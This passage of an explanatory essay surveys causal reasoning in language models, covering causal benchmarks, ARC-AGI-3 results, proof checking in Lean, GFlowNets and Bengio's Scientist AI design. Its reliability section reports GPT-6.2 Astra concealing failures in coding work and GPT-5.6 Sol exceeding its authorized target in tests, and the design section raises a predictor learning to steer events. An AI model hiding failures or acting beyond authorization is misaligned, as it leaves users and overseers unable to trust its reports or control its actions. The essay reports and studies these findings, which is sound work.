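The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. "Kelp causes Ziklo" leaves open whether Ziklo could also happen without Kelp, and "Kelp and Ziklo together cause" a third event leaves open what happens if only one of them occurs. Dai and colleagues classify CounterBench as ambiguous. The worked examples in the five-step prompt would have shown a model how to read such sentences, and the doctoral students had practice questions and detailed guidelines. A model that consistently misreads the questions can also score 50%. On four of the five types of question, GPT-4o mini scored exactly 50% because it gave the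 same answer every time. Models that answer without guidance have not solved CounterBench, but the scores alone don't show whether they fail to reason or read the questions differently from the people who wrote them.

Arithmetic errors can also be mistaken for failures of causal reasoning. Dai and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 18 kinds of question, most of which require a number rather than "yes" or "no". It averaged 46.1%. It scored 58% on questions about average treatment effects, but only 39% on the plain difference between two observed groups, which requires no causal reasoning. Fine-tuning on about 66,600 examples helped here too, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 25.1% to 53.0% and improving its results on causal benchmarks from other sources.

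### Knowing when the data cannot answer

A language model that can run code doesn't have to do much of the arithmetic itself and can analyse real tables of data. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve such models in *CausalDS*. For each scene, their program generates a new causal model and a table of observations, and a language model turns the causal diagram into a story. The tested model reads the story and writes code to analyse the table. To check whether the answers depended on familiar topics, the researchers changed only the story and the variable names in some scenes, and the results stayed stable.

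All twelve models recovered the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly. They differed much more in deciding whether the diagram and the data were enough to determine an effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks marked simply right or wrong in an exam modelled on real datasets, and 90.4% in a harder exam. In the harder exam, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85.4% and Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, passed 47.4%.

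The models' most common reasoning mistake was claiming that an effect could be calculated when the diagram did not allow it. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Subsoil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning that it influences the treatment (irrigation) and affects the outcome (erosion) only through the treatment. An instrument determines the average effect only under further assumptions, for example that irrigation causes the same amount of extra erosion in every field. The models often made their mistake when a scene included an instrument, which can seem to make up for the missing measurement.

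Some models that correctly answered nearly every question with a definite answer recognized only about half of the questions that had none. If the hospital had not recorded severity, for example, the right answer would be that nobody can tell from its records whether the treatment helps. Given the causal hierarchy theorem, failing to recognize such questions is a serious gap. Most benchmarks don't test for it because, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, they supply all the information the calculation needs.

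Every model also overstated the accuracy of its estimates, giving 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred near the true value but was too narrow to include it. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate in the harder exam but came fourth overall because its intervals were poor.

In 2026, the best models can work out a causal diagram from a clear description and do the standard calculations, especially if they can reason at length or run code. They are less reliable at recognizing when a question has no answer and at stating how uncertain an estimate is. The story in these exams supplied the causal relations, so the results are not evidence that a model could discover them from the table alone.

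### People make similar mistakes

These failures would count more heavily against language models if people avoided them. Psychologists often test people on problems in which two independent causes have the same effect, such as rain and the water cart both wetting the road. A wet road makes rain 71% likely, but if we then learn that the cart has passed, the probability falls back to 20%, because the cart already accounts for the water. This is called explaining away. If we know nothing about the road, learning that the cart has passed should not change the probability of rain. People tend to explain away too little, and to treat the two causes as if one made the other more likely.

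An early comparison, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), found strong explaining away in GPT-4o but none in Gemini-Pro or GPT-3.5. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found it in 27 of 30 models, and 24 showed it more strongly than people. OpenAI's o3 correctly treated the two causes as fully independent. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports the same overall pattern. Overloading the problem with extra text made models link the independent causes more often, but still less often than people did.

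Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 language models to choose between two endings for short everyday scenarios. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People chose the intended answer 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, while Gemma 4 12B, whose errors most resembled people's, scored 61%.

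Irrelevant details had large effects on people's answers. In one scenario, 79% of people answered that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer for stew. People also did better on problems about someone standing south of a distant city than on the same problems about someone south of a painting. Inattention doesn't fully explain these errors, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they got the same question again.

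Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and language models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. To support this, they examined Gemma's attention heads, the transformer components that carry information between tokens. Some heads responded mainly to the abstract relation in a scenario, such as "north of", and others to its content, such as a painting. Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the abstract ones had less effect than switching off heads at random.

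Some of the human errors may be reasonable interpretations. In a story that mentions a stew and a stove, someone usually cooks the stew, so a reader may assume that Ali has moved the pot. The internal analysis explains what makes a model's errors human-like, but it does not explain what makes its answers correct. The strongest models avoided many of these errors and so resembled people less, but Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine how the models avoided them.

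### What an answer reveals

A system can have a causal model and still give wrong answers. People who say that the stew gets warmer presumably know that a stove heats only what is on it. GPT-4o's score on CounterBench rose from 52.8% to 89.4% without any change to its weights, so the model already had much of the necessary ability. Gemma contained attention heads that respond to abstract relations, even though its human-like answers depended more on other heads.

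Correct answers can be just as misleading. The random forest answered 86.8% of CLadder's questions correctly with no representation of causes. Questions on which shortcuts and causal reasoning lead to different answers provide stronger evidence. In the hospital example, giving the effect as a rise of 15 points is better evidence of causal reasoning than answering "yes". The evidence would be stronger still if the model gave the same number when the question replaced patients with machines and severity with rust, and declined to give a number when the records left severity out.

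These tests also bear on whether a separate world model would help, because CLadder, CounterBench and CausalDS state the causal relations in the prompt. Chen and colleagues analysed the mistakes models made on CounterBench when given an earlier step-by-step prompt, and found that 86% came after the model had identified the causal relations correctly. In those cases, a separate world model would only have supplied relations the model had already identified.

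## What frontier systems do in unfamiliar environments and in use

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Unlike the causal benchmarks, it comes without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules by playing. At launch, the best AI system scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard test setup and 100% in an adapted setup.

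These scores have the same weakness as the hospital's records, because they don't come from a randomized experiment. Each new model differs from the last in many ways at once, and its developer keeps most of them secret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier model, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale. The tested systems also combine a network with written reasoning, memory and sometimes tools.

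### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 handmade environments. After each action, the system receives a text version of the new frame and the number of the current level. It has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested the environments on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The score depends on how a system's action count compares with this baseline, so trying everything at random scores very low.

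A player who presses a button and sees an object turn has made an intervention. A system playing the game can therefore collect the kind of evidence that the hospital's records lacked. Its main obstacle is choosing informative actions and drawing a general rule from a few results, rather than the causal hierarchy theorem.

The frontier models of spring 2026 did badly in unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to copy a target picture. Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth step that one action turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. This pattern, which ARC Prize calls "true local effect, false world model", was the most common failure.

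The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. A model could even win a level without understanding the game, much as the taxi networks produced good moves from an inaccurate map. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

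### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Scores rose quickly after that. In the table, the standard-setup figures for the two November models come from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Most of the other figures appear in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
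| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists 97.7% as Fable 5.2's overall result, presumably from an adapted setup, since the model scored 79% on the standard one. Fable 5.2 leads in one column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other, so even the ranking of the two models depends on the software around them.

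Many other models of the same period can hardly play ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static visual puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from examples chosen by someone else is evidently much easier than finding one by experiment.

Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it must have guessed them from what it already knew about such puzzles. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits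 training on data from the genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's efficiency is harder to explain by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A system that experiments so little has to predict what most of its actions will do. The environments also have fixed rules, which makes them unusually close to the conditions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues. But the theorem requires success at a family of goals in one environment, and each level of a game sets only one goal.

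ARC Prize says that Astra "clears this bar" for building causal world models, but also says that the games, unlike the real world, are deterministic and closed-ended. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well Astra would perform where the same action can have different effects at different times.

### What the adapted setup supplied

The two setups differ mostly in how much the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move from the record that remained.

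OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarized older material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair. From September it published results for both setups. It treats one as a comparison of models through the same minimal interface, and the other as a measure of how well each model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

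For GPT-6 Astra, the setup mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. If "none" does switch off private reasoning, keeping such reasoning can't explain the whole gain, and the better handling of older material must account for much of it.

The adapted setup is not a separate world model, because it stores only what the same network produced or received. It contains no rules, map or simulator of any game, and it can't be queried for the effect of an action. In one respect it is further from Bengio and Hu's proposal than the standard setup is, because outsiders can't read the private reasoning it preserves but can read the notes in the standard setup.

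### World models that the network writes

Those visible notes come closer to a separate world model. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it planned. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), facing west and carrying nothing. This note represents a state, and other notes recorded transition rules, such as which control rotates an object.

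*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent using GPT-5.6 wrote manuals for the 25 public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 using these manuals, so the knowledge in them was separable from the network that had acquired it. However, a manual may contain winning moves as well as rules, and a system can follow a list of moves without a model of the game.

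Astra went further when ARC Prize let it write and run code, in a setup called PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third to predict the movements of patrols, and a fourth to compare predictions with what happened. These programs meet the definition of a separate world model, since a person can run and check them without Astra. ARC Prize cautions that the human testers had no such tools, so the result measures the model and its programs together.

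A much smaller system also benefits from written knowledge. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an agent on an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game with short batches of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Without training on the test games, it scored 75.56 on a competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices, none of them decisive by itself, so the files alone don't explain it.

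Marcus, who advocates hybrid systems, calls the discovery of Astra's notes "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The notes support the view that explicit, structured descriptions help with unfamiliar problems. But they also weaken the case for building such structure in by hand, because a trained network produced it unprompted, in its own notation. Marcus adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works or how robust this ability is.

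### Finding a proof and checking it

Producing an answer and checking it are easier to separate in mathematics than in games. Although GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble with ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI reports that it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about covering a graph with closed loops. Mathematicians can check such a proof by reading it, or someone can translate it into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and let a program check it.

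A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a program checks that each one follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. The program applies the same rules whether a person or a network wrote the proof. An invalid step makes the check fail, even if it might convince a human reader. People still have to make sure the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture.

This resembles Bengio and Hu's division of labour between a compact set of rules and a large network that searches for answers. Lean, the explicit system, made the proof trustworthy, but it could not suggest which steps to try, and the models had found the proof before the Lean version existed. Automatic checks of this kind may still have helped to train the models.

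Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, during testing, Claude Fable 5.2 translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a checkable form in 30 hours. Mathematicians had found that proof in the 1990s. The network did the laborious translation, but it did not come up with the proof or make the final judgment on whether it was correct.

Few other subjects have anything like Lean. No program can confirm that a biography is accurate or that a summary of a court case includes everything important.

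### Wrong answers and unwarranted confidence

In those subjects, a user depends on the model to know when it doesn't know. A blog post from May 2026, *[GPT-5.5's Humiliation] 'Memorization King' AI, Scores 0.43 on Unfamiliar Games?* (2026), gives "hallucination rates" of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are easy to misread. Tests of factual knowledge often calculate the rate only over questions that the model fails to answer correctly:

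hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 50, the first gets 43 wrong and says "I don't know" to 7, so its rate is 43/50, or 86%. The second gets 18 wrong and declines 32, so its rate is 36%. Both know the same amount, but the first gives more than twice as many false answers. If the published figures use this definition, they measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so GPT-5.5 could have the highest rate and still know the most.

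Bengio and Hu want a world model that represents its own uncertainty, which would help a system decide when to decline. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are both large language models, so the gap between 36% and 86% suggests that training can greatly change this behaviour within the same general approach.

Overconfidence also persists in later models. GPT-6 Astra passed more tasks than any other model in the harder causal exam by Leban and colleagues, but the intervals it gave for its estimates were too narrow. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) reports that, in testing by OpenAI itself, GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failures in its coding work twice as often, but notes that the headline doesn't identify the comparison model. A programmer who relies on the model's report may believe that a task is finished when it isn't.

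Other measures of reliability have improved sharply. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their limits. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a benchmark of professional work that Mowshowitz describes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on alignment, four times the previous best. It did so largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz still found that the model often misjudges what the user wanted, even though it solves extremely hard problems.

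### The 2023 prediction

In 2023, Bengio and Hu doubted that scaling alone would stop language models from making factual errors and behaving unpredictably. The evidence supports them on this narrow point, since the strongest models still produce confident false statements, and a newer model can be worse than an older one at reporting that it has failed.

The record gives less support to their diagnosis that merging knowledge with inference tends to produce an overcomplicated model of the world. GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes about games it had never seen. A network that can do this doesn't need to keep an accurate model of every situation in its weights, because it can build a small one when a problem requires it. Tenenbaum thinks people do something similar.

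Nobody has tested the literal prediction, because no developer increased scale and kept everything else the same. Between 2023 and 2026, laboratories also added reinforcement learning on long written reasoning and changed their data and the software around their models. In the clearest single improvement, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same weights after the software stopped discarding what the model had already worked out.

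## Training a separate probabilistic world model and an inference network

GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes about each game while playing it, whereas Bengio and Hu wanted training itself to produce a compact model of the world that a second network could learn from. In their method, a learner finds causal hypotheses that could explain the data and gives each one a weight. It then uses these hypotheses to generate as many questions with answers as its computing power allows. A large network trains on these questions until it can answer new ones quickly.

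Researchers have implemented parts of this approach on small problems. Bengio has been working on a far more ambitious version, the Scientist AI, but its design has moved away from the original division into a world model and an inference network.

### Weighing theories and averaging their answers

In their 2025 plan for the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues weight each theory by its posterior probability:

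P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor, the prior, halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so it favours short theories. The second factor measures how well the theory fits the data. A theory three bits longer than another has an eighth of the other's prior, so it has to make the data eight times as probable for the two theories to end up equally probable.

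To answer a question, the system averages the answers of all the theories according to their weights. Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally probable. According to one, a patient has a 90% chance of liver damage, and according to the other, 2%. The system should answer

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46

Ordinary training doesn't require a network to average over theories. If both theories fit the data equally well, the network can learn either one and confidently answer 90% or 2%. The average of 46% still reflects the possible danger. If an experiment then produces a result that had a probability of 80% under the first theory and 20% under the second, the theories' weights become 80% and 20%, and the average rises to 72.4%.

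Averaging over several theories matters even more when a system generates its own training data, because a network trained on a single wrong theory could learn that theory's mistakes from an unlimited number of examples. Bengio and colleagues think this may be one reason systems with learned world models have had less success than systems given the rules. A program that searches a flawed model for good plans tends to find "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. Using several theories reduces this risk, but their average will still contain any error they all share.

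The plan also makes the world model depend on the inference machine. Calculating exactly how well a theory fits the data can be too hard, so the inference machine may have to estimate the fit. Theories that are difficult to compute with would then tend to get too little weight. Bengio and colleagues regard this as useful. The equations of quantum physics cover large molecules in principle, but a system with limited computing power predicts better with the approximate theories of chemistry. The best world model therefore depends on what the inference machine can do with it, as well as on how short it is and how well it fits. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, it helps to learn about gliders.

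### How a GFlowNet samples explanations

Possible theories are usually far too numerous to list and weigh one by one, so a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to sample them. It builds an object step by step, and training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its score. If three explanations have scores of 6, 3 and 1, a well-trained GFlowNet returns them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while a system trained to maximize the score would always return the first.

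Suppose a cellar has flooded and there are three possible explanations. A blocked drain scores 6, a burst pipe scores 3, and both together score 1. Each score could be the explanation's prior probability multiplied by its fit to the data, on any scale. The network starts with an empty explanation and adds either the drain or the pipe. It can then stop or add the other cause. "Both" is the only explanation it can reach in two ways, because it can add the causes in either order.

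Training tries to satisfy an equation called the trajectory balance condition for every path from the empty explanation to a finished one:

Z ∏ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) = R(x) ∏ P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the partial explanation after t steps, x is the finished explanation, and R(x) is its score. The forward probability P_F is the probability that the network takes a particular next step. The backward probability P_B divides the credit for a partial explanation among the steps that could have led to it. The symbol ∏ means multiplying these probabilities over all the steps in the path. Z is the total of all the scores, which is 10 in this example.

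Most steps here have only one possible predecessor, so their backward probability is 1. The explanation with both causes has two, and we can give each a backward probability of one half. The condition then fixes how often the network should follow each path:

| Path | Score × backward probabilities | Probability of the path (divide by Z = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Drain, stop | 6 × 1 | 60% |
| Pipe, stop | 3 × 1 | 30% |
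| Drain, pipe, stop | 1 × ½ | 5% |
| Pipe, drain, stop | 1 × ½ | 5% |

The network should therefore begin with the drain 65% of the time, and then stop in 60 of every 65 cases. An untrained network might choose each option half the time. If its estimate of Z is 10, the left side of the equation for "drain, stop" is 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5, while the right side is 6. Training reduces the mismatch by making these steps more likely or by raising the estimate of Z.

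The condition gives the right proportions because the backward probabilities of all the paths to the same explanation add up to 1. Adding up the equation over those paths gives Z × P(x) = R(x), so the probability of each explanation is its score divided by Z, the total score of all explanations. The network learns Z during training without having to list all the explanations. But when there are very many paths, training can check only some of them, and the network may miss a good explanation that it never builds.

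### Causal diagrams and chains of thought

Causal diagrams suit this method because the number of possible diagrams grows so quickly with the number of variables. There are 25 diagrams without loops for three variables, 29,281 for five, and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, trained a GFlowNet to build a diagram by adding one arrow at a time, never completing a loop. With five variables, they could score every diagram to compute the exact posterior, and the network's samples approximated it well. On larger simulated problems and on real data, the method compared favourably with other ways of approximating the posterior.

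Sampling from a posterior is a natural way to handle questions that the data can't settle. For example, one of the Corr2Cause problems left three possible diagrams for A, B and C. If all three are equally probable, a good sampler returns each a third of the time. A causes B in only one of them, so the system should give a probability of one third that an intervention on A would change B.

The same approach can also improve a language model's reasoning. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treated the chain of thought as a latent variable, an unobserved step between a question and its answer. If z is a possible chain of thought, its score is

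R(z) = P(z | question) × P(answer | question, z)

Suppose a model writes a careless shortcut 50% of the time and careful working 10% of the time. The shortcut leads to the right answer in 10% of cases, and the careful working in 90%. Multiplying these probabilities gives scores of 0.05 for the shortcut and 0.09 for the careful working. If these are the only two options that matter, a GFlowNet should choose the careful working 64% of the time, although the original model wrote the shortcut five times as often. Hu and colleagues report that this kind of fine-tuning adapted language models, with little data, to tasks involving several reasoning steps or the use of a tool.

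In this method, the original language model scores chains of thought, and a fine-tuned copy learns to produce good ones. The original serves as the source of knowledge and the copy as the inference machine. This fits Bengio and Hu's recipe in one way, since the second network learns from questions put to the first. But the knowledge is still in the weights of an ordinary language model, so it is neither compact nor easy to inspect. Amortized inference can evidently be useful without the kind of separate world model Bengio and Hu wanted.

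These experiments are much smaller than a model of the world would have to be. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods only on theories in specialized domains, and that these theories were short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to write. They said no one had yet shown how the methods could scale further.

### Learning from thousands of invented hospitals

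Other researchers have trained inference networks to estimate the effects of treatments, using artificial data. A program invents many causal models, and for each one it generates a table of observations and calculates what an intervention would do. The network learns to predict the result of the intervention from the table. It can then estimate a treatment's effect from a new table, such as a real hospital's records, without further training.

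Two systems from 2025 work this way. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues trained *CausalPFN* on artificial data in which no hidden variable affects both the treatment and the outcome. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues trained *Do-PFN* on many different causal structures, and it doesn't need to be given the causal diagram for new data. Both groups report that their systems perform well compared with specialized methods for estimating causal effects.

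Such a network can average over theories without listing them. The two hospital worlds, for example, have records that look identical, but if everyone received the treatment, 50% of patients would recover in world A and 75% in world B. A network trained on equal numbers of examples from each world would get the same records with two different answers, and would minimize its average error by predicting 62.5%. That is also the Bayesian answer if both worlds are equally likely.

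The network's causal knowledge comes from the choice of artificial worlds, which builds in the assumptions that the causal hierarchy theorem requires. If the training data included only world A, the network would output 50% with high confidence, and the real hospital's records would not lower that confidence. When *CausalPFN* analyses a real table, its estimate relies on the assumption that the table omits no common cause, such as the severity of the illness.

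Artificial data have an advantage here because records of actual patients rarely include the true effect of a treatment. The results support Bengio and Hu's claim that a network can learn fast inference from questions generated by causal models. They don't show whether a system can first learn a good world model, since people wrote the programs that generate the worlds. The network that answers the questions is also trained end to end, and only the source of its training data is separate.

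### Separating facts from what people said

The Scientist AI was supposed to learn its theories from data about the whole world. The 2025 plan kept Bengio and Hu's two components. In a talk that November, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, added a "truthification pipeline" that would write verified facts and people's claims in different forms. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.)

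This idea became central to the revised design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). Before training, a process called contextualization turns all text into statements that are either true or false. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results become factual statements. By default, everything else becomes a record of who said what, where and when. For example, "The Earth orbits the Sun" can be a factual statement, while the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is recorded as something the Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025. Even text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", becomes a true statement once the record includes who said it.

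The truth of a recorded claim then becomes a latent variable, which the system has to infer. *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Ordinary pre-training would make a language model more likely to repeat the sentence. A system trained on the recast text would learn more about the people who write such things, but would not necessarily assign a higher probability to the Earth being flat.

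For example, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a news site would publish it with a probability of 80% if it were true and 30% if it were false. A report on the site then raises the probability of the claim to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If a second, equally reliable site publishes the claim independently, the probability rises to 88%. But if the second site copies the first, the probability stays at 73%. To tell these cases apart, a system needs a record of the sources and some knowledge of how they influence one another.

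### A Predictor and an Explainer

The main component of the 2026 design is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true, with or without other statements as context. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs 0.05. Bengio launched the organization LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system.

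A language model also outputs probabilities, but these are probabilities of words. Even if a text leaves no doubt that a road is wet, a language model may give "wet" a probability of only 40%, because "soaked" and "slippery" would also fit the sentence. The Predictor's probability should depend on the state of the road and not on how people would describe it.

A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might help answer a question. For the new drug, it might propose "the drug blocks an enzyme that the liver needs". The Predictor then estimates how likely this statement is to be true, how likely liver damage is if it is true, and how likely liver damage is if it is false. If the estimates are 50%, 90% and 2%, the averaged answer is again 46%. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results. It can also show the statements to the user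 as an explanation.

These longer calculations can also help train the Predictor. If its direct estimate of the probability of liver damage is 20%, but its other estimates imply 46%, at least one of its estimates is wrong. Bengio and colleagues want training to remove such inconsistencies. They also require that whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer's latent statements include one about whether that claim is true. This should help the Predictor learn to judge truth in subjects where the data contain few verified facts.

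The design uses Pearl's idea of intervention to handle forecasts that influence what they predict. Suppose a bank's chance of failing rises linearly from 10% if the published forecast of failure is 0% to 90% if the forecast is 100%. With a forecast of q, the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8q, so only a forecast of 50% remains correct after publication. The Predictor has to treat publication as an intervention, do(forecast = q), and estimate its effects. But its training must not reward it for the effects of its published forecasts, or it might learn to steer events.

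The paper's safety theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is how common such Predictors are among untrained ones with similar errors, multiplied by how much training could favour them. No one can calculate either number directly.

### What remains of the separation

The Explainer suggests what to consider and the Predictor evaluates it, much as a network searches for a proof and the Lean program checks it. But Lean applies explicit rules, whereas the Predictor is a trained neural network that both holds the knowledge and computes the answers. So the Explainer and the Predictor don't correspond to Bengio and Hu's world model and inference machine.

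Fornasiere and colleagues describe the causal model as implicit in the Predictor, which they call the estimator. Parts of this model become explicit when the Explainer proposes causes and the Predictor evaluates them. A person can inspect those parts but can't examine the whole model apart from the network. They still aim to eventually give the system a full causal world model.

The biggest remaining differences from a language model are therefore in the data and the training target. Bengio said much the same in an April 2026 interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, adding that the new approach could reuse most of the techniques and data behind current models. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could even work as a language model. To find the probability that "wet" comes next in a text, it would estimate the probability that the text continues with any of the continuations that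 begin with "wet".

This differs considerably from the 2023 argument, in which a small world model was meant to prevent overfitting. In the 2026 design, the prior favors simple theories and defines the probabilities that the Predictor should learn. The Predictor's own knowledge doesn't have to be compact or modular. If the design succeeds, it will be better evidence for changing what a single network learns than for storing knowledge and computing answers in separate components.

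Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn about facts and not just about what people say, because a single fact, such as that a certain compound is poisonous, can explain thousands of statements by different people and also has to agree with measurements and other facts. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. A widespread false belief can also explain thousands of statements. Measurements should expose the error where they are plentiful, but where they are scarce, the Predictor may have trouble distinguishing what is true from what most people believe.

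### The missing algorithm and the missing experiments

The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Someone, or some program, has to decide which records count as facts, and this is difficult because a thermometer reading can come from a broken thermometer, and a table in a scientific article is also a claim by its authors. The cautious default is to treat doubtful records as claims, but this leaves the system with fewer facts to learn from.

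The paper similarly defines the training objective as one that only the Bayesian posterior minimizes, but Bengio and colleagues don't supply a complete, tested procedure for reaching it. Their argument for accuracy assumes that the Predictor gets closer to the posterior as training continues. Even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would only give the best conclusion from the data and the prior, and that conclusion could still be false. This qualifies the 2025 plan's claim that only computing power limits the inference machine, because more practice on generated questions can't correct a mistake that the theories share.

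*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique, argues that identifying the correct causal model requires causal assumptions or actions, no matter how much passive data is available. It also argues that a system that can't seek out information will be worse at science than one that can. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that a system relying on such descriptions would only index existing knowledge.

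The critic is right about passive observations, as the causal hierarchy theorem shows. But the Scientist AI's data would include the results of experiments, and its theories would have to fit the order of events in time. The 2025 plan also proposes using the system's probabilities to design new experiments that people could carry out. The critique is stronger as an argument about speed, because a system that chooses and runs its own experiments, as GPT-6 Astra does in a game, doesn't have to wait for someone else to run them.

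Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the Predictor gives a statement the same probability after paraphrase or translation, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". They also suggest testing it in subjects where almost all the training data consist of claims. These tests would show whether recasting the text works as intended, which the theorems assume.

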